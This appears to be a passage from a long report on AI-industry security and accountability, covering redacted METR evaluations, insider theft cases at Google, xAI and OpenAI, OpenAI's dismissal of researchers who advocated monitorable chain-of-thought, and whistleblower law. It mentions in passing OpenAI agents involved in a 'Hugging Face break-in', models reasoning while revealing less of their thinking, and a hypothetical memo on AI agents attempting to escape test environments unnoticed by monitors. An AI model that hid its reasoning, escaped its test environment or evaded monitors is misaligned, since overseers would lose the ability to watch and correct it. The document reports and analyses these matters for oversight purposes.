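The most likely explanation is that two different sets of terms applied. METR began the assessment on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the October agreement. McCandlish wrote that the work "began well before and is separate from" the embedded evaluators whom Anthropic had promised to admit. He did not compare the redaction terms, so his post alone does not show that they differed. But METR stated at the top of its report that anything non-public could be redacted, which is incompatible with a limit to narrow categories.

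The November redactions therefore do not show that Anthropic broke its October promise, or that the promise works. Anthropic could have applied the narrower rule to METR's report, which was still unfinished when the company announced the rule, but it did not. McCandlish said he thought the company had made the right decision but was still weighing the pros and cons.

METR's first report under the October terms will be a better test. METR will then be able to object that a redaction falls outside the agreed categories, which it could not do in November because there were none. But if Anthropic defines the categories to cover all the information about computing power and training that it considers commercially sensitive, it could remove much of the same evidence again.

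## Theft and espionage by insiders: court cases and company records

Anthropic redacted METR's evidence partly because competitors could use it to go faster. Competitors can also get such information from a company's own employees, but few cases have reached the courts. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets, and he is appealing. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, faces a criminal charge that prosecutors have yet to prove. xAI has sued its former engineer Xuechen Li for allegedly taking confidential material.

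### Linwei Ding and Google

Ding joined Google in May 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the centres' hardware, software and the AI models they ran. Google restricted its most sensitive documents to employees whose duties related to them. But the duties listed in the indictment concern GPUs, which Google buys from another company, while at least three of the seven categories of stolen secrets concern TPUs, the AI chips Google designs itself. A narrower need-to-know rule might have kept the TPU documents from him.

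On 21 May 2022, Ding began copying text from Google's files into the Apple Notes program on his work laptop. He converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account, and he continued until May 2023. Google had software that logged certain data transfers, but prosecutors said Ding's method helped him avoid immediate detection.

The documents described Google's chips, the network equipment connecting them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They would have helped a competitor build machines for training AI models, but none of the seven categories consists of model weights.

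Published figures for how much the former Google engineer took vary because they count different things. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* put the number at more than 500 files in March 2024, and the February 2025 indictment raised it to more than 1,000. Evidence at the trial covered more than 2,000 pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that the government considered 105 of the documents trade secrets.

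Even 2,000 pages is a small amount of data. At 3,000 characters a page, the text alone would be about 6 megabytes. RAND's example of a strict limit on outgoing data, 400 kilobytes an hour, would let that through in 15 hours, and Ding took almost a year to copy the files.

Three weeks after the first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent almost five months in China that winter and attended meetings with Rongshu's investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing AI supercomputers, and he did not tell Google about either company.

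### How Google found out

Google noticed Ding in December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China to a second personal account. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He also signed a statement that he had deleted all non-public information from his job. According to the Justice Department's account of the trial, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement.

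On 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. The company cut off his network access, searched his activity records and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on three days when he was in China.

Google therefore had the information it needed long before it understood what Ding was doing. If it had searched his records on 8 December instead of accepting his assurance, it might have found the earlier uploads then. By the time it searched them, he had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. Google's security staff collected his laptop and phone on 4 January, and the FBI searched his home two days later.

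### A conviction for theft, but not for espionage

The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he knew or intended his conduct would benefit a foreign government. His lawyers argued that he never intended to use the documents to help his company or the Chinese government. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes one of them, Grant Fondo: "he apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did."

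In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven of Ding's espionage convictions because there was insufficient evidence that Ding knew or intended that his thefts would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge upheld the seven theft convictions. His order concerned what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents that prosecutors cited in the indictment to show that Ding wanted to help the Chinese government date from November and December 2023. They include a presentation quoting Chinese AI policy and an application to a state-backed talent programme.

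The courts have established that Ding stole Google's secrets, but not that he did it for China. The Justice Department's description of the January verdict as the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges is therefore now out of date.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of 10 years, but the standard range for his case was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, partly so that Ding could care for his son, and argued that the publicity and the damage to his career would deter others. The judge was not persuaded, and Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes him calling the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property."

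Ding must also cover Google's losses of more than $189,000 and pay a fine. Mint gives the fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500.

In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, which also reports his appeal. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reports that the sanctions cover five Chinese entities. The sanctions are a government decision and do not restore the espionage convictions.

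### xAI's claims against Xuechen Li

xAI sued Li in 2025. A commentary, SC Media's *What the recent xAI case taught us about insider risk*, describes him as a trusted engineer who allegedly downloaded confidential material about Grok, xAI's AI model, and left for a competitor. He also allegedly deleted logs to hide what he had done. The commentary does not explain how xAI discovered this or give Li's response.

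These are one side's claims in a civil suit, so they are much weaker evidence than Ding's conviction. If the claim about the logs is true, xAI let an employee erase the record of his own actions. A company can prevent this by sending logs to a system that monitored employees cannot change.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the OpenAI conference room

Alfozan, a Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (Combs, 2026) reports that he previously worked at Meta. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in a San Francisco conference room where OpenAI's leaders met and briefed government officials. According to *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026), the criminal complaint alleges that he had no authority to enter the room or take part in its meetings.

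OpenAI's security team found the recorder on 30 September 2026. It was about the size of a thumb, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI believes someone installed it around 28 September. Its contents were encrypted.

Prosecutors cite several kinds of evidence against Alfozan:

- Cameras recorded him near the room on several dates before the discovery.
- He allegedly used an internal AI tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives worked. The Indian Express adds that he searched for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and for which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.
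- A chatbot account linked to his spouse sent prompts about building a continuous recorder and encrypting its memory card. It also asked about the device's MAC address, a code that identifies a particular piece of network hardware.
- On 5 October he allegedly entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. That day, security staff found his unattended bag in another room with a second, similar recorder inside.

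The MAC address may be the strongest link between the prompts and the recorder, but prosecutors would still have to show who typed the prompts. The Justice Department's announcement does not mention any charge against the spouse.

Federal agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October. He is charged with illegally intercepting conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, and not with espionage or theft of trade secrets. According to the court filing, he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. Commenting on the case, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, spoke of protecting American technology from foreign threats. Alfozan's lawyer denies any foreign plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). Alfozan is presumed innocent unless convicted.

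OpenAI fired the employee and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. A recorder in a meeting room would normally capture conversations instead, perhaps about research plans or methods, and OpenAI's statement does not cover what was said.

### How openly OpenAI's staff share information

Some former employees were not surprised by the recorder. In November 2026, The Indian Express published an account based on five people familiar with OpenAI's security practices. They said staff had been warning the company's leaders and board about weak security since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

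Their main concern was how much an ordinary employee could read. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access to it could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on Slack and GitHub. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them.

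Three of the people added that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools without anyone checking whether the changes made them less secure.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said that the monorepo does not contain all its code, the critical details of its models, or their weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work, and another said that in August the company had reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve security.

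Most of this reply is compatible with what the staff described, because protecting the weights does not protect the methods. The accounts differ over how important the widely available information was, and the public cannot judge that. An independent reviewer could learn a lot by checking what an ordinary employee can open.

OpenAI and Anthropic have used openness to attract researchers and encourage new ideas. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April, thinks competition explains more. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security."

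Sharing information widely within a company also helps outsiders who break in. In 2023, a hacker took details about GPT-4 from Slack channels that all OpenAI staff could read. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the monorepo. That October, another security company, Cathedral Systems, said it had reached Anthropic Slack channels containing sensitive details about models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records. Vetting employees would not have stopped these intruders, but need-to-know rules could have limited what they found.

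### What court cases cannot show

Court records cover only insiders who were caught. In his August ruling, Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Yet Google took 19 months to discover it, and did so only after Ding had uploaded more files and promoted his own company at a public event. A more careful employee who sold the same documents quietly might never have appeared in court.

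The cases therefore don't show how common theft is. One conviction could mean that Google caught the only thief, or that it caught one of 20. Companies may also dismiss an employee without telling the public, to avoid embarrassment or because they lack proof.

General statistics on insider threats do not measure the proportion of AI researchers who steal. SC Media, citing unnamed industry reports, claims that insider threats account for 60% of data breaches. Even if that is correct, it is a share of known breaches in all industries.

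Neither Ding nor Alfozan was an outside evaluator, so companies that fear evaluators will carry secrets to rivals cannot cite these cases as examples. No such case is known, but this is weak evidence of how evaluators will behave, because very few worked inside AI companies before the autumn of 2026.

### Controls that might have helped

The table compares each case with controls like those that RAND and Brass-Gershovich et al. recommend. For Li and Alfozan, the allegations are taken as true for the sake of argument.

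| Case | Control that might have prevented it | Control that might have detected it sooner | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's uploads | Blocking uploads from work laptops to personal accounts; narrower access to chip designs | Alerts for repeated uploads to a personal account; a full search of his records on 8 December | He could still have photographed his screen or remembered key ideas |
| Ding's undisclosed companies | A duty to declare outside work, which Google's contract already restricted | Regular screening of staff with sensitive access, including public business records | Screening intrudes on many innocent employees |
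| Li's alleged downloads | Limits on how much one employee can download | Logs on a separate system that he could not alter | A patient employee can stay below the limit |
| Alfozan's alleged recorder | A locked room that opens only for authorised staff | Frequent searches for hidden devices; alerts for unusual questions to internal AI tools | An authorised participant could still record or remember a meeting |

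## Employees who disclose: dismissals, secrecy agreements and whistleblower law

A monitoring system that could have caught Ding's uploads would also flag an employee who sends a safety document to an outside evaluator. Her employer then has to decide whether she was stealing, being careless or whistleblowing, which means reporting danger or wrongdoing she learned about at work.

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information, as Geo News (2026) reported. The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on making the company's models safe. They deny the accusation and call it a pretext.

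### From a proposal about reasoning to a leak investigation

OpenAI and the researchers disagree more about the reasons for the dismissals than about the events before them. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors.

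In the summer of 2026, some AI company employees discussed efforts to build models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to make this change. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the proposal.

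OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made Korbak its technical point of contact. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

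Greenblatt was therefore investigating OpenAI's agents with the company's permission while campaigning against a kind of model the company might want to build. A message to him could be part of the investigation, part of an authorised discussion of the proposal, or neither.

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that a new technique made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he also said he was concerned about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak.

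OpenAI's security team called in several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages to him. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages, which are deleted automatically after a chosen time. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

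### OpenAI's reasons and the researchers' replies

OpenAI's first statement accused the three researchers it fired of handling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 8 October the researchers published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

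Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason for firing him only in conversation. By his account, the company said he had lost its trust because of how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

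Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he believes the company fired all three researchers for putting safety above its near-term interests.

Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders also cited their disappearing messages. A company spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley.

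Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. In UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, she says she received this access for recruiting work and later asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. She says that almost a year after her request she accidentally opened a sensitive email on her phone, told the executive soon afterwards and did not share the contents. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself. If so, the one specific reason Wang says she received does not explain her dismissal, and OpenAI has not publicly given another.

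All three deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. In Korbak's case, this presumably means information he had no permission to share, since METR could not have studied the agents' logs without seeing confidential material. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* also reports that they deny being The Information's source and say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives.

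Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking confidential information to The Information. He told the Journal that he takes confidentiality very seriously and never shares such information with reporters. OpenAI could accept his denial and still believe that its employees told him more than they should have.

### What neither side has made public

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke, and press reports leave this unclear. The Journal wrote that OpenAI suspected a leak about the internal designs of its models. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, cites a BBC report that some of the information was an outside organisation's analysis of those models. OpenAI would have a stronger case for secrecy about a model's design than about an analysis that was mostly evidence of risk.

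Because the messages were set to disappear, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use the deleted ones to show whether the researchers leaked anything. This is a good reason for a company to require staff to contact evaluators through approved channels that keep records. But Korbak's defence of the setting is also reasonable, because a thief who unlocked his phone would find fewer messages to read.

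OpenAI had evidently tolerated harsh public statements from both Korbak and Balesni, which gives some support to its claim that it did not punish criticism. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had written, while working there, that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans.

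Other facts support the researchers. OpenAI dismissed three leading advocates of readable reasoning at the same time, soon after a report that its new model revealed less of its thinking. The three say they received no written explanation. Thezvi accepts that an employer may have legal, ethical and practical reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. Those reasons would not prevent OpenAI from giving the details to the three researchers, and Balesni has publicly invited the company to write to them.

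Both accounts could also be partly true. A company can dismiss a critic for breaking a real rule that it ignores when other employees break it. It would help to know whether other OpenAI employees used Signal to discuss work with outsiders, and what happened to them, but that information is not public.

### Developments since the dismissals

In their letter, the researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to keep its safety staff talking openly with outside researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations, though agreeing required little of the company until it put them into practice.

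Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. That has not happened. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, including METR, although METR had wanted broader terms. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions of those agreements unacceptable.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI's chief executive 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted it to promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

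According to the lawmakers' letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, the employees took their concern to executives, as a company would normally ask them to, and this did not prevent the incident.

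Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he is a party to the dispute. The account suggests that some employees may be afraid, but it doesn't establish how many. A survey could measure the number only if staff trusted that their employer would not see their answers and the results included people who had not volunteered to complain.

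### The 2024 dismissals

Wang wrote, "We were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances." In April 2024, OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on that team. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

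*OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* summarises Aschenbrenner's later account of his dismissal. The official reason was that he had shared a document of ideas with outside researchers about six months earlier. He said he had removed sensitive material first. He had also sent the board a memo criticising the company's security, and he said OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. Izmailov's account is much less well known.

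Aschenbrenner's case resembles Balesni's. Each man says he shared a document with outside researchers only after removing anything sensitive, and each lost his job after the company accused him of mishandling information. An employee who relies on her own judgement about what to remove risks her employer later disagreeing about what was secret. She would be safer if someone with authority approved the edited version in writing before she sent it.

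The cases differ in what the employee learned afterwards. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him which document it objected to, so he could describe it publicly and let others judge. Balesni and Korbak say they still don't know which of their communications were the problem.

### Secrecy agreements

Former employees can also lose money for speaking. A non-disparagement agreement restricts them more than an NDA does, because it forbids even true criticism that reveals no secrets.

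In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, which made it hard for outsiders to tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had nothing to criticise or had promised not to. Daniel Kokotajlo said he gave up his shares to remain free to speak, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. After the Vox report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it dropped the terms.

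That July, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that the severance and non-disclosure terms in OpenAI's agreements were illegal. They said the terms required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct such reports, whatever an employee has signed. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures.

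Senators from both parties wrote to OpenAI. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reports that a group of five led by Brian Schatz asked about the agreements. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, also asked OpenAI to describe its reporting channels and say whom those channels report to, which matters because a complaint about an executive is of little use if that executive receives it.

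### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter entitled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of its 13 signatories withheld their names. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reports that they wanted researchers to be able to raise concerns internally and publicly without fear of retaliation. The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

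- Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by taking their shares.
- Employees could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Current and former employees could criticise the company publicly if they protected its trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

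The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee who wrongly concluded that the other routes had failed could publish something dangerous. When many employees can each decide to publish, the least patient one decides for all of them, which is known as the unilateralist's curse. The second principle reduces this problem by giving employees a confidential alternative. It would also let them take a risk document to an independent expert body, which is close to what a worried employee might want from METR or Apollo Research.

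The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal conduct, and many AI risks did not yet involve breaking any law. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI, told a Senate committee that September that staff needed a clear point of contact and legal protection. Saunders (2024) also wanted mandatory outside testing with shared results, which would make the public less dependent on insiders willing to risk their jobs.

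### Whom whistleblower laws protect

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable AI models to be more open about safety and gives some of their employees whistleblower protection. The table compares it with California's general whistleblower law, the EU's rules, and a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

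| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they can report | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk; a breach of the law's transparency rules | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or another such employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem |
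| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees generally | A suspected breach of state, federal or local law | Government bodies, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Workers, including contractors, former staff and applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company's own channel or a public authority; the public under strict conditions |
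| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology | Managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |

SB 53 sets a high threshold by defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is real, but does not have to prove it.

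Whether SB 53 protects a worker also depends on her job. A researcher who tests models for sabotage would probably qualify. An engineer who happens to find evidence of sabotage while repairing a database might not, and a contractor would not. They would then have to rely on general whistleblower law, which protects the engineer only if she reasonably suspects that something illegal has happened.

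SB 53 also requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The company must give whoever files a report monthly updates on its investigation, and must normally share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. A warning like the one OpenAI's two employees reportedly gave could reach the board even if the executives who first heard it did nothing.

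The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People with a professional connection to an AI company can use it anonymously, and staff can ask them follow-up questions through it. The Commission said that from 2 August 2026 the EU Whistleblower Directive would protect people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. An employee in San Francisco could send a report to the AI Office, but she might find it hard to enforce European protection against an American employer.

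The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill some of the gaps in SB 53 by protecting contractors and workers outside safety jobs. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, but it had not become law by the end of that year.

### Giving a document to an outside evaluator

Suppose a safety researcher in California finds an internal memo showing that her company's monitoring system missed several attempts by AI agents to escape their test environment. She gives a copy to evaluators from a private nonprofit without approval because she thinks they need to see it, and the company fires her.

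SB 53 would probably not protect this disclosure. Her job qualifies, and the memo may well describe a catastrophic risk, but a private evaluator is not on the list of permitted recipients. The general California law and the federal bill also leave out private evaluators. A tester who worked for the US government might count as a federal authority, but one from the UK AI Security Institute would not.

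The EU directive would offer little more protection. It covers people who go public in some circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. Privately giving a memo to one evaluator is not a report to an authority, and it is not clearly a public disclosure.

The company might also sue her. Federal trade secret law gives immunity to people who disclose secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to evaluators, so she would be much safer taking the memo to a lawyer or to California's attorney general. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026 and sued the company in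 November. He would have been interested in an employee's evidence about that incident. No court has tested the claims in the suit.

She could also tell her manager that the evaluators need the memo and explain the danger it describes. SB 53 would protect that conversation if she had reasonable cause to believe that the danger met the law's threshold. If the company refused to share the memo, evaluators who knew it existed could ask for it by name.

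If she had both warned her manager and given the memo to the evaluators, the company might say it fired her only for sharing the memo. Most employment in California is "at will", meaning an employer can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not illegal. Under SB 53, she would have to show that her warning probably contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway, and the unapproved memo would be its best evidence.

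Balesni, Korbak and Wang would face a similar difficulty if they relied on SB 53. They say they raised safety concerns internally, which the law may protect if those concerns met its threshold. OpenAI says it fired them for a different reason. A court could require the company to produce evidence it has not made public and ask how it treated other employees who broke the same rules.

For contact with evaluators, company policy can matter more than any of these laws. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees embedded there, so the researcher could probably give them the memo as part of her normal work if it did not reveal a model's architecture or another excluded subject. At OpenAI, if she approached Apollo Research's team on her own, they would have to involve the company before discussing the memo with her, and she could be dismissed for sharing it.

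## Anonymous and pseudonymous researchers: what protects them and what exposes them

Employees of AI companies may withhold their names because they could lose their jobs for speaking. Some sign public letters anonymously, so readers have to decide whether the signatories work where they claim to. People who have never worked for an AI company may also hide their identities. Some study or test models under pseudonyms because the company could close their accounts or sue them. Others use pseudonyms to criticise safety organisations because they may later need a job or a grant from the same small field.

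### Omega's critiques of safety organisations

In 2023, an account called Omega published long critiques of Redwood Research and of Conjecture, a London AI safety company. Its main authors described themselves as a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community, which is closely involved in AI safety. Omega called itself anonymous, but it was strictly speaking pseudonymous, because it published all its posts under one name.

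The authors wrote that using their real names would not be "a wise move, professionally speaking". They said people mostly criticised safety organisations in private, where newcomers choosing an employer did not hear it. Under the pseudonym they could say publicly that most of Conjecture's published research was low quality, that applicants would generally do better elsewhere, and that funders should wait until the company had addressed their concerns.

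Readers could check much of Omega's argument about research because it named the essays it was criticising, explained what evidence they lacked and compared them with papers it thought better. Omega also calculated that $10 million would pay for about 33 years of one person's work at $300,000 a year, and anyone who disagreed with that annual cost could redo the sum. Conjecture saw a draft, and Omega published the company's response with the critique.

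The claims about character were much harder to check. Omega wrote that Conjecture had misrepresented itself to funders and governments, but gave few details because its sources had asked for confidentiality. It acknowledged that the company would find the charge difficult to answer. It also said that its authors often could not cite themselves as witnesses without risking revealing who they were. If several claims came from private sources, readers could not tell whether the sources were several witnesses or one of the authors. A reader commenting in *Brief reflections on the Conjecture post and it's reception* doubted that ordinary forum users could judge such matters.

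The authors warned readers not to assume that they were unbiased or had nothing to gain. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a reply on the same forum, demanded that they disclose their funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest. It accepted that anonymous criticism can be useful for whistleblowing, but argued that it is clearly open to abuse when unnamed critics suggest that an organisation stop hiring and raising money until it has answered them. It also appealed to the traditional right to face one's accuser.

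That right matters more when an unnamed witness makes an undated charge, which an organisation can hardly defend itself against, than when an anonymous critic attacks its published essay.

The demand for disclosure was reasonable, and Omega could have met part of it without giving names. The reply's author stated that they did not work for or fund Redwood, Conjecture or Anthropic and had no close friends there. Omega could likewise have said whether either of its authors had applied for a job at Conjecture or competed with it for money. Nobody could have verified the answer, so the reply suggested that a small panel of trusted people from different organisations privately review an unnamed critic's credentials, funding and biases. The accusation that Omega engaged in "gossip and slander" is less convincing, because the reply identifies no false statement.

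### Signatures without public names

Readers of a letter such as "Right to Warn" mainly need to know that each anonymous signatory is a real person who works, or has worked, at the company.

An organiser can privately check that an anonymous signatory works where they claim to. The signatory shows proof of employment, such as a contract or staff badge, and the organiser publishes only a description such as "current OpenAI employee". This prevents outsiders from signing and one person from signing twice. A message from a work email account would also prove employment, but the employer may be able to see it.

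Checking where a letter's anonymous signatories work creates a list of names that must be kept secret. A hacker could steal the list or a court could order the organiser to hand it over, so the safest course is to delete each name after checking it. The published description of a signatory can also help identify them. "Current employee" might fit several thousand people, while "current employee working on interpretability" might fit 20. Even a perfect check confirms only where someone works, not whether they have seen the problem the letter describes.

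### Why testers hide their names

In 2022, two people writing together as janus published an essay through Conjecture that described a large language model as a simulator, able to imitate many characters depending on the prompt. Omega did not need to know who janus was to assess the essay. Omega believed AI safety researchers had liked it more than anything else from Conjecture, but criticised it for offering little evidence for its boldest claims.

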